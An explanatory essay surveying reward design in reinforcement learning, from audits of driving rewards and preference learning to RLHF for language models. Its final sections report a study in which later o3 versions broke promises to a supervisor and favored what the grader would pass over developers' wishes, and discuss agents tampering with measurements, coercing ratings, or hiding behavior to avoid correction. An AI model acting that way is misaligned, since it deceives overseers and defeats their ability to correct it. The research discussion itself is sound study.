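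| Problem | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Rewards for how to drive instead of for results | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| A higher return for a drive that everyone considers worse | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| More tolerance of crashes than people would accept | All 9 |
| Loopholes that an agent can learn to exploit | One mild case |
| Something important missing from the reward | All 10 |
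| Weights adjusted by trial and error | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 |

The remaining check is whether a reward counts any result twice. For example, separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both count the damage to the car.

Knox and colleagues tested whether reward functions rank drives correctly by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the crash a higher return. Knox shows how this can happen with a reward of 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. Four steps followed by a crash earn 4 − 1 = 3, while staying parked earns 0. One of the audited functions, published by Min and colleagues in 2019, gives up to 1 per step for speed and −10 for a collision,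 so eleven steps at top speed outweigh a crash.

Even a correct ranking of these two drives may tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the break-even point between staying parked and a gamble on driving, the same method that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to define utility. Knox gives an example in which a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If the chance of success is p, driving breaks even when

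10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. Since the crash happens halfway through a trip, the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per crash, which is 55 km if each trip is 10 km. Any safer policy has a higher expected return than leaving the car parked. For driving to beat parking only above 100,000 km per crash, the penalty would have to be about 100,000 instead of 50.

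Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States would earn more reward by driving than by parking, based on the researchers' rough estimate for such drivers. One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which real-world safety standards don't apply. The figures don't measure how often the trained cars crashed. The researchers also calculated them without discounting, although nearly all the papers used a discount in training.

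A designer might set a small collision penalty because a large one would teach a beginner never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for a beginner changes as its driving improves, while the goal stays the same. The designer could instead start training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value. A designer can also lose a large penalty by accident, because some learning programs limit every reward to a range such as −1 to 1. A penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision then counts no more than a reward of 1 for arriving.

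### Hints mixed with goals

In the 13 papers with shaping, cars earned rewards for behavior such as staying near the center of the lane, steering straight, overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles. This behavior usually goes with good driving, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one paper, the designers noted that their car didn't follow the best path partly because it always tried to stay in the center of the track.

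True goals also conflict with one another, since saving fuel can discourage the acceleration that avoids a collision. Knox and colleagues explain that if fuel and safety have the right weights, giving up some of one for the other makes the whole drive better, whereas a hint can let the agent collect more reward while the drive gets worse.

Eight of the papers they studied in detail contained hints. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints would preserve the best policy, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Deciding what counts as a hint takes some judgment, particularly when a paper never states its true goal. Without that statement, a reader also can't tell whether a car drove badly because it learned poorly or because it learned to maximize the wrong thing.

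Trial and error makes this harder to notice. The designer trains an agent, watches what it does, changes the weights and repeats until the behavior looks right. Knox reports a separate survey of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function this way. The resulting weights may suit only the learning program and length of training used. Knox and his coauthors found in experiments that a reward function that works best with one learning setup can be inferior with another.

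Knox and colleagues accept designing hints by trial and error, as long as the designer keeps them separate from the reward that defines the task, because hints are part of the learning method. They also accept trial and error when an agent's mistakes change the designer's mind about what the task is. But changing the reward only to make the agent learn faster replaces the goal with one that happens to suit the agent.

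### Building a reward from stated objectives

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure that avoids tuning the reward to a learning program. A designer who isn't an expert starts by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. Someone who wants a car to avoid traffic and construction probably wants to save time, and someone who wants it to avoid tolls wants to save money. The designer then chooses a measure for each of these deeper objectives, such as the trip's duration in seconds and its cost in dollars.

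The second step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a diagram of which quantities cause which others and assigns each a measurement cost. A quantity is covered if the designer measures it or if all its direct causes are covered. For example, if speed and distance fully determined fuel use, a designer who measured both could leave fuel use out. A standard network algorithm then finds the set of measurements that covers every quantity at the lowest total cost.

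The third step sets the weights by asking the passenger about imaginary trips. Suppose only time and money matter, and a minute is worth somewhere between $0 and $1 to her. The first question might be whether she would pay $5 to save ten minutes. If she would, a minute is worth at least $0.50, so the next question is whether she would pay $7.50. Each answer halves the range, and ten answers narrow it to about a tenth of a cent. With more objectives, the possible weights form a region in several dimensions, and each answer cuts off a large part of it. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

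The procedure assumes the person answers every question correctly. Because each question concerns weights that are still possible, the answers can never contradict each other, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage. But it also means the procedure can't detect a mistake. If a minute is worth $0.45 to the passenger but she accepts the first offer by mistake, her later answers can only lead to $0.50, even if they are all accurate.

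It also assumes that a weighted sum can express what she wants, which rules out giving safety strict priority over saving time. The questions also become hard to answer when they involve a rare disaster. Few people could say how many hours of delay are as bad as one serious crash, and a large error in that number would reproduce the problem the audit found.

Shi and Knox assume that each objective has a suitable measurement and that the designer can work out what causes the results. But their suggested measure for avoiding collisions, peak acceleration, is also high when a car brakes hard to avoid a child. They recommend using several measures when an agent could exploit one of them. Replacing results with their causes can also bring back rewards for how to drive, since speed is a cause of collisions. Fuel use doesn't rise in a straight line with speed, so a weighted sum of speed and distance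 may represent it badly.

Their weights apply to measurements of whole trips, and not all of these can be split into rewards for single steps. Time and money add up along the way, but for peak acceleration the state would have to record the highest value so far, just as it had to record the worst moment of a medical procedure. Shi and Knox base their estimates of how many questions and how much computing time the third step needs on earlier work in optimization. They don't test the procedure on people or train an agent with the result. They also allow the designer to add hints if the finished reward is too hard to learn from, but the designer would then need potentials, or some other safeguard, to keep the agent from pursuing the hints instead.

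## Inferring ends from choices: why Alice ate the vegetables

A designer who can't write down what someone wants can try to infer it from what that person chooses. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she likes them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

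Eating vegetables is a terminal goal if Alice wants it for itself, and an instrumental goal if it is a means to good health. In reinforcement learning, a terminal goal belongs in the reward function. An instrumental goal should affect only the value function, because reaching it raises the return Alice can expect later. If a learned reward function includes some of the value function, it will reward means as if they were ends.

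### Standing in line forever

Marklund and colleagues show how much harm this can do with an example of three states, which they call the common state (reward 0), the instrumental goal (reward −1) and the terminal goal (reward M, where M is large). The same structure appears if Alice loves a certain band. She spends most of her time waiting for tickets to go on sale (the common state), then has to stand in line for a step (the instrumental goal) before she can enjoy the concert (the terminal goal). Afterward she goes back to waiting.

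An agent who plans her time can choose to move or stay. Moving takes her from waiting to the line with only a small probability ε, but always takes her from the line to the concert. Staying keeps her where she is, except that the concert always ends after one step.

The agent should maximize the long-run average reward. If it always moves, Alice spends 1/ε steps waiting on average, one in line and one at the concert, and then the cycle starts again. The average reward is

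(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 99/102, or about 0.97. The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets by keeping Alice in line forever.

Suppose the agent's reward function is correct except that it gives 5 for standing in line. Staying in line then earns 5 per step, while always moving earns (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore keeps Alice in line, where her true average reward is −1. Any reward above about 0.99 for standing in line has the same effect, even though the concert earns 100, because the agent has to wait about a hundred steps after each concert before it can earn anything again.

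Standing in line is easy to reward by mistake because it has a high value. Marklund and colleagues define the value of a state by how much the agent can expect to collect from there onward, compared with the long-run average. In this example, with values measured relative to waiting, a small share of value is enough to make standing in line look rewarding:

| State | True reward | Value | 97% reward, 3% value |
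|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In line | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| At the concert | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

An agent that maximizes the numbers in the last column keeps Alice in line. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward conflates reward and value to degree β (beta) if, apart from its zero and unit, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

Their first theorem states that, for any minimum degree of conflation above zero, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead the agent to the worst possible average. The proof shows that M above 9/β² and ε below β/3 are enough. For β = 0.1, that means M above 900 and ε below 1/30. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of just over 2% already traps the agent.

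Rewards for means can be harmful here, even though they encourage the agent to do what a person would do. The agent collects the reward for being in line again at every step, and nothing cancels it. In potential-based shaping, such rewards are harmless because they cancel out.

### How comparisons turn value into reward

A common way to learn a reward function, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017, is to show people pairs of short trajectories and ask which they prefer. The learning program looks for rewards that best explain the answers, assuming that

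probability of choosing the first = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the sum of the rewards in the first trajectory minus the sum in the second. If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the first is larger by 1, it is 73%.

People also think about what will happen next. Someone choosing between two cars, for example, may consider how well each will age. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models this by adding the value of the last state to the rewards that came before it. The standard formula has no term for value, so a program that uses it attributes any effect of value on people's choices to reward.

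Marklund and colleagues' second theorem assumes that people choose according to this model but the program uses the standard formula. Each comparison is between two single steps from the same state. The reward for the starting state cancels, so only the values of the two end states affect the choice. If such comparisons link all the states, directly or through others, the reward learned from unlimited data is the value function plus a constant. Under this learned reward, Alice would earn 97.1 more for standing in line than for waiting.

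The third theorem applies this result to the three-state example. The agent ends up with an average of −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, provided M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01, so this can happen even if the concert is only moderately good. Longer trajectories produce a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to cause the same problem.

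### When the mistake is severe

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of an environment that make conflation dangerous. High-reward states are hard to visit often, and some high-value states with reward well below average are easy to visit often. They haven't proved that these features cause severe harm in general, and they think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems.

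A similar pattern appears in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained with a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent could keep collecting reward at the top, while completing the level ended the game. This supports the proposed mechanism, though one game isn't enough to tell how common it is.

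Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. Under a reward learned from comparisons of their sessions, each short success might count as an end in itself. Since a cured patient no longer needs therapy, the AI could earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the AI might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

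### Many rewards for the same behavior

Better data can't always solve the problem, because different rewards can produce the same behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that explains observed behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterize all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. These always include a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal, so Alice's choice of vegetables is consistent with her being indifferent to every outcome.

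One way to exclude this explanation is to choose the reward function under which departing from the observed behavior would reduce Alice's total reward the most. But this adds an assumption about how strongly she cares, which her behavior doesn't establish.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify data by which changes to the reward would leave the data the same, even if there were an unlimited amount of it:

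| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The best actions in one environment | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Actions with random errors of a known form | Potentials, and how reward is divided among an action's possible results |
| Error-free choices between short trajectories | Often, how much better one trajectory is than another |
| Choices between short trajectories of various lengths, with random errors of a known form | Rewards for steps that can't happen |

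Random errors can be informative because people make fewer of them when the difference in return is large. If Alice chooses one trajectory over another 73% of the time, the formula above implies a difference of 1. But Skalse and colleagues caution that such inferences depend heavily on the exact form of the errors.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, suppose a lottery ticket wins half the time. Rewards of 10 for winning and −10 for losing give the ticket an average of 0, and so do rewards of 0 for both outcomes. As long as the odds stay the same, it doesn't matter which reward function the agent learns. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the ticket is worth 8 under the first reward function and still 0 under the second.

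A new environment can expose the ambiguity about Alice in the same way. Suppose that, if she cares only about taste, vegetables are worth 1 and any ice cream is worth 0. If she also cares about health, vegetables are worth −1 for taste and 2 for health, while ordinary ice cream is worth 1 for taste and −1 for health, so the totals are the same as before. A healthy ice cream would be worth 0 if she cares only about taste, but 1 + 2 = 3 if she also cares about health. If she does care about health, an assistant that had learned the taste-only reward would wrongly pass over the healthy ice cream.

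### Preferences and mistakes

These methods assume that Alice chooses well or makes errors of a known form. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that without some such assumption, behavior reveals nothing about what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behavior. Alice's choice fits at least three descriptions:

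- She wants vegetables and always chooses the best option.
- She wants ice cream and always chooses the worst option.
- She chooses vegetables whatever she wants.

For any reward function, some planner would produce Alice's behavior, so we can't infer her reward function from her choices alone. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because strange pairings of planner and reward function can be about as simple as the sensible one.

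In a more realistic case, Alice says she wants to be healthy but eats ice cream every night. She may lack willpower, or she may care more about ice cream than she admits. An assistant that treats her choices as mistakes will hide the ice cream, while one that treats them as what she wants will buy more. We can't tell from what she ate which assistant is right.

### Summed reward or regret

Experiments can test how people make choices if the researchers already know the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared the standard model, which uses summed reward, with one based on regret. Regret measures how far a trajectory falls short of the best possible decisions. When nothing happens by chance, it is

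regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

where V is the highest return available from a state. Suppose each move costs 1 and a robot is five moves from its goal. Two moves toward the goal and two moves away both have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each half the time. Moving toward the goal has a regret of 5 − 5 = 0, while moving away has a regret of −5 + 2 + 7 = 4. Using regret in the same formula gives a 98% chance that people will prefer the moves toward the goal.

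Knox and colleagues taught online participants to play a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface, while coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. After practicing, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives.

The researchers recruited 143 people. They excluded 58 for poor scores on a test of the rules and another 35 for preferring to hit a sheep at least once. The remaining 50 participants provided 1,812 preferences.

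Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, with an average error score of 0.573 compared with 0.620. Random guessing would score 0.693. Roughly speaking, the regret model gave the participants' actual choices a probability of 56%, and the summed-reward model gave them 54%. A third model, which could weight the parts of the regret formula separately, scored 0.548. It weighted the value of the end state almost as heavily as the summed reward, but the value of the starting state only about half as heavily. Participants therefore looked ahead, though not exactly as the regret model assumes.

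The researchers then used each model to learn a reward and tested the resulting policy on the same map. With the first 1,437 preferences, the regret model produced nearly perfect driving, while the standard model did worse than moving at random. Both members of each pair in this batch had the same number of moves before the game ended, so adding a constant to the reward for every move didn't change the standard model's predictions. Such a constant can still change the best policy, as in the bicycle example.

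Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of preferences only to help the standard model. With all the data, both models produced nearly optimal driving, but the regret model did so more often with small samples. On 100 new maps with the same rewards, the difference between the models was not statistically significant.

The study is good evidence that people consider more than summed reward, but weaker evidence that regret leads to better agents. The participants also didn't have to work out what they themselves wanted, because they were judging by a reward they had just learned, and progress in the game was easy to see.

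People who judge by regret would cause a different error from those who judge by value. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines programs that interpret regret-based preferences as preferences for summed reward. The reward learned for each action is the negative of its regret. In the concert example, staying in line would earn −1.97 per step and always moving would earn 0, so the agent would take Alice to the concert. According to Marklund and colleagues, the best policy stays the same if the program learns these numbers exactly, but agents using approximate numbers performed poorly in tasks that end.

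### Telling ends from means

Marklund and Van Roy solve this by learning the reward and the value function separately, using a formula that contains both. The concert example shows how choices can distinguish them. Alice could join the line now and stand in it for an extra step, or join one step later. Both trajectories end with her in line, so the value of the last state cancels. If she prefers to join later, she doesn't enjoy standing in line for its own sake.

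Marklund and Van Roy's method can also handle mistaken beliefs. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a move to the left. A program that explains her choice by regret, using the correct map, would infer that she likes the left edge. Their method can assign the left edge a high value but no extra reward, because it doesn't require her beliefs to be correct.

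They tested this with two simulated people who had the same goal but different beliefs about whether the robot could pass through the walls. The method recovered the same reward from both. On a grid of only 25 cells, it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, for rewards ranging from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both trajectories in each pair ended in the same cell.

Marklund and colleagues' supporting theorem assumes that people expect the effects of any short trajectory to fade eventually, which excludes choices with permanent consequences, such as an irreversible injury. They also warn that separating ends from means perfectly may be too difficult. In the concert example, even a small amount of value left on waiting in line would keep Alice there.

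Observing people in several environments can also help. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier studies that reduced ambiguity by combining behavior from different tasks. Offering Alice a healthy ice cream would distinguish between the two explanations of her first choice. But new environments can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's stranger explanations. In any environment, someone who always chooses the worst option under a reversed reward function behaves exactly like someone who always chooses the best option under the original one.

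The assistant can also ask. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, uses the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. The genie could have asked whether he meant to include food. Van Roy recommends that agents keep learning about the reward as they act, especially when uncertainty about it creates a large risk.

The assistant could also ask about an environment that doesn't exist yet, such as whether Alice would still choose vegetables if the ice cream were just as healthy. Her answer is also behavior, so the assistant must assume that she is sincere and knows what she would want. This assumption is reasonable for a question about dessert, but less so for a choice she has never faced.

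## Language models trained on a single score

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, answers so many questions that nobody could write a separate reward for each. Companies instead collect people's choices between answers, learn a reward from those choices and train the model to maximize it. That single number has to represent accuracy, kindness, safety and whatever else people want from an answer.

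### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model gives each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, used in the previous section to compare trajectories, converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that an annotator chooses the first answer.

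Suppose annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The first figure requires a score difference of 1 and the second a difference of 2, so A could score 3, B 2 and C 0. The formula then predicts that annotators will choose A over C 95% of the time. If they choose A only 70% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

Training adjusts the reward model, usually a large neural network, to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. With rewards of 3 for A and 2 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so less probable choices change the rewards more.

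The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes a round of this training as multiplying each answer's probability by e^(βr) and rescaling, where β (beta) sets the strength of the training. If A and B are the only possible answers and start out equally likely, the model gives A 73% of the time with β = 1, as often as the annotators chose it, and 99% of the time with β = 5. Strong training also magnifies errors in the score. In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured how the learned score and the true reward diverge as training gets stronger.

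### A sum with one term

A reply is a trajectory with hundreds of steps, and each step adds a piece of text. The reward model usually scores only the finished reply, so every earlier reward is 0 and the return has only one nonzero term. Models trained to write code often get a single reward too, such as 1 if the finished code passes its tests.

Since the state can include all the text so far, the score can depend on whether the model repeated itself or kept a promise it made ten lines earlier. But the trajectory ends with the reply or the task, so it doesn't include what happens to the user afterward.

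Suppose a student asks for help with a Spanish exercise. The full solution is worth 3 to the student now, while a hint is worth 1 now and another 4 at the exam. Over the whole term, the hint has the higher return, 5 to 3. An annotator will favor the solution if they look only at the reply, but may favor the hint if they think about the exam. The score therefore reflects later effects only if the annotator foresees them.

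Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, and David Silver call this "human prejudgement" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They also point out that annotators do the value function's job by estimating how things will turn out. The annotators' forecasts become part of the reward, which can teach a model to treat means as ends, as in the example of Alice and the vegetables.

### Many annotators, one number

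Training usually pools choices from many annotators. Suppose three groups of equal size compare a short, a detailed and a friendly answer:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Detailed | Friendly |
| 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Short |
| 3 | Friendly | Short | Detailed |

Two thirds of the annotators prefer the short answer to the detailed one, two thirds prefer the detailed answer to the friendly one, and two thirds prefer the friendly answer to the short one. To match each majority, the reward model would need a difference in reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but differences around a cycle always add up to 0. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, although every annotator has a clear ranking.

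*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* connects this old voting paradox to the design of reward models. A reward model first converts an answer into a list of features, its representation, and then computes the reward from the features. The paper proves that the error beyond the unavoidable randomness of people's choices splits exactly into two parts:

excess error = embedding loss + agreement cost

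Embedding loss occurs when answers that people distinguish have the same features. Agreement cost occurs when the answers have different features but no set of rewards fits the comparisons between them.

Suppose the features show only whether an answer is detailed, so the short answer and the friendly answer look the same. The detailed answer wins half of its comparisons with those two on average. Equal rewards fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is 0, but the embedding loss is about 0.057 per comparison. With features that distinguish all three answers, the embedding loss is 0 and the agreement cost is about 0.057, so the total error is the same.

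In tests on artificial data and on people's preferences for jokes and kinds of sushi, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the representation grew. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. This is weaker evidence against rich representations than it seems, because a reward model doesn't have to use every feature. If the model fit the same data as well as possible, adding features could never raise its total error, so any rise must come from how the researchers fitted or measured the rewards. The agreement cost is harder to dismiss, because collecting more data doesn't remove a cycle in the preferences.

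Pooling preferences can also go wrong without a cycle. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer an answer with a joke by 1 unit of utility, and the other 20% find the joke offensive and prefer the plain answer by 10. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses the joke 73% of the time and the second almost never, so annotators choose it in 58% of all comparisons. The reward model then scores the joke 0.34 higher, and a language model trained on that score with β = 10 would tell the joke 97% of the time. But if the two groups' utilities are comparable, the joke lowers average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so an equally weighted sum, which Harsanyi's theorem allows, would favor the plain answer.

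The reward model makes this mistake because its training data doesn't show which group made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that rewards learned from such hidden differences rank answers by a Borda count, a voting rule that counts how often each option beats the others. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on whether a third is included. Suppose three annotators rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. With only A and B in the data, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher reward. If C is included and all pairs are equally common, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B now gets the higher reward, although the annotators' preferences are the same.

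Some researchers have replaced the reward with a model that predicts how often one answer beats another. They can then train a language model to give a mixture of answers that no other answer beats more than half the time. For the short, detailed and friendly answers, that means giving each one a third of the time. This method works even when preferences form a cycle, but it doesn't produce a single ranking of answers.

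Another approach is to keep the groups separate. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, cites work on "pluralistic alignment", including data that records individual feedback and methods that learn a personal reward for each user. A personal reward would solve the problem of the joke, since each user could get the answer they prefer. It wouldn't determine what the model should do when one user's request harms someone else.

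### Preferences that the system can change

A personal reward still has to represent the person at a particular time. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning uses a fixed number for each state and action, while human preferences drift, even during a long session of comparing answers. Micah Carroll and colleagues consider the harder case in which the AI system itself changes what people want, and ask whose reward should count, and at what time.

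Suppose an assistant chooses between serious news and gossip for ten weeks. At first the user values a week of serious news at 3 and a week of gossip at 2. After one week of gossip, the user's tastes change, and gossip is worth 5 and serious news 1. The better plan depends on which tastes count:

| Tastes that count | Ten weeks of serious news | Ten weeks of gossip |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the start | 30 | 20 |
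| The user's tastes each week | 30 | 2 + 9 × 5 = 47 |
| The user's tastes at the end | 30 | 50 |

A Markov reward can express any of these rows if the state records the user's present tastes and, for the first row, the original ones. The difficulty is choosing a row. If current or final tastes count, the assistant gets more reward by changing the user's tastes than by satisfying them. If the original tastes always count, the assistant has no reason to help the user develop new ones and would keep choosing children's books for someone who had grown up. Requiring approval under both the old and the new tastes would block the gossip, but it would also block many changes that people are glad of afterward.

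Scoring each reply separately limits the problem, because a reply's score then doesn't depend on how the user's tastes change later. But the same short horizon caused the trouble with the Spanish exercise. If a designer extends it to include the student's exam, training can also reward the model for influencing what the student will later approve of.

### Reward as a training signal

All these repairs assume that a better reward function gives a model better goals. Alexander Turner disputed this in 2022, arguing that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and so shapes a network without specifying the network's goals.

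Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can. Its network was processing trash and cans when the reward arrived, so the update strengthens its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. The robot doesn't need a concept of reward for this to happen. In the simplest algorithms of this kind, the reward scales the size of the update, so a reward of 2 at half the learning rate has the same effect as a reward of 1 at the full rate. Actions the robot never tries produce no updates, so even if the designer assigns a reward of 1,000 to pressing a certain button, that reward has no effect unless the robot presses it.

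One objection is that training favors agents that get a lot of reward, so the most successful ones should be those that want reward. Turner replies that training equally favors anything that reliably goes with reward, such as wanting the trash to be gone. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet few people make that their overriding goal. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy don't prove the objection either, because they usually assume that the agent tries every action repeatedly, which would be fatal in the real world.

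Turner predicts that trained agents won't mainly pursue reward, and he claims that reward shouldn't be understood as a measure of how good outcomes are. The second claim is too strong if he means it to cover every use of a reward function. A designer can use the numbers to rank policies without training anything, and the claim doesn't affect the axioms for writing a preference as a reward. But Turner is right that a correct ranking doesn't ensure that the trained agent cares about what the ranking expresses. His prediction also needs to be qualified for language models, which learn about reward from text before any reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he hadn't understood this, and that training on human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward.

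### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests the first claim. A model's grader is the process that scores its output. When the developers and the grader favor the same behavior, a model that does what its developers want acts identically to one that does what its grader rewards. The researchers therefore changed what a model believes about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed too. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior changes.

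Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because models may recognize it as a test. The researchers instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards one way of writing a loop and that the company's leadership wants another. For the second copy, they said the reverse. The measure is

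grader gap = how often copy 1 uses the first style − how often copy 2 does

The documents need to name two opposed authorities. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might infer that users share it and adopt the style for the users' sake.

To validate the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

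They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. The models' choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), adds that the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

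The most striking test involved honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
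|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it was trained on any documents, the late version already broke its promise at about the 87% rate in the table, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

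These results count against Turner's prediction, at least for this model. In its written reasoning, the late version sometimes compared what leadership wants with what the grader would mark as a pass, and then chose what would pass. But the experiment measures how behavior depends on beliefs, so it doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible as wanting reward. The findings also come from one training run and mostly from coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, and judged that none accounted for the trend.

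Turner's second claim fits the results better. No reward function in that run encoded the goal "do whatever the grader prefers, even against the developers". As the early examples with unreachable states showed, reward can't distinguish two policies that differ only in situations that never arise. A conflict between grader and developer may never arise in training, and the reward is then compatible with both a model that values honesty and one that is honest only when it expects honesty to score well.

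### Rewards from measurements

Silver and Sutton want to keep reward but base it on what happens in the world, and they call such rewards grounded. For example, the reward for a cake recipe could come from somebody who eats the cake and reports how it tasted, rather than from an expert who judges the recipe in advance. The taste report also comes from a person, but it measures a consequence of the recipe. Their other examples include exam results for a language tutor and carbon dioxide levels for a scientific agent, which could work toward its goal for months or years.

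To let users choose the goal, they suggest a neural network that combines measurements into one reward according to what the user asks for. For "improve my fitness", a simple version might be

reward = w₁ × hours of sleep + w₂ × steps taken − w₃ × resting heart rate

The agent learns by itself how to increase this reward, while the user's reports of satisfaction adjust the weights. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning. The Spanish student's exam would count even if no one had foreseen it, and different users could have different rewards.

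Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that such agents are coming but rejects the plan for controlling them. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) points out that a powerful agent could raise the fitness reward by forcing the user to exercise, or by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent tutoring Spanish could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to force the user to give good ratings.

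Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this, and argue that people could correct a bad reward function step by step. If an agent began turning everything into paperclips, signs of human distress would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that getting this right will need an enormous amount of research.

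Byrnes answers, first, that a clever way of choosing between sets of weights doesn't help if every available set leads to dangerous behavior. Second, correction by trial and error works only while the agent can't plan around it. A capable agent that expects its designers to change its reward may hide what it is doing until they can no longer do so. The first answer rests on examples, which show that many simple formulas fail but not that all possible ones do. The second is more general, though it assumes an agent that pursues its present goals far into the future. Making the goals short-term would weaken the incentive to hide, as Byrnes accepts, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

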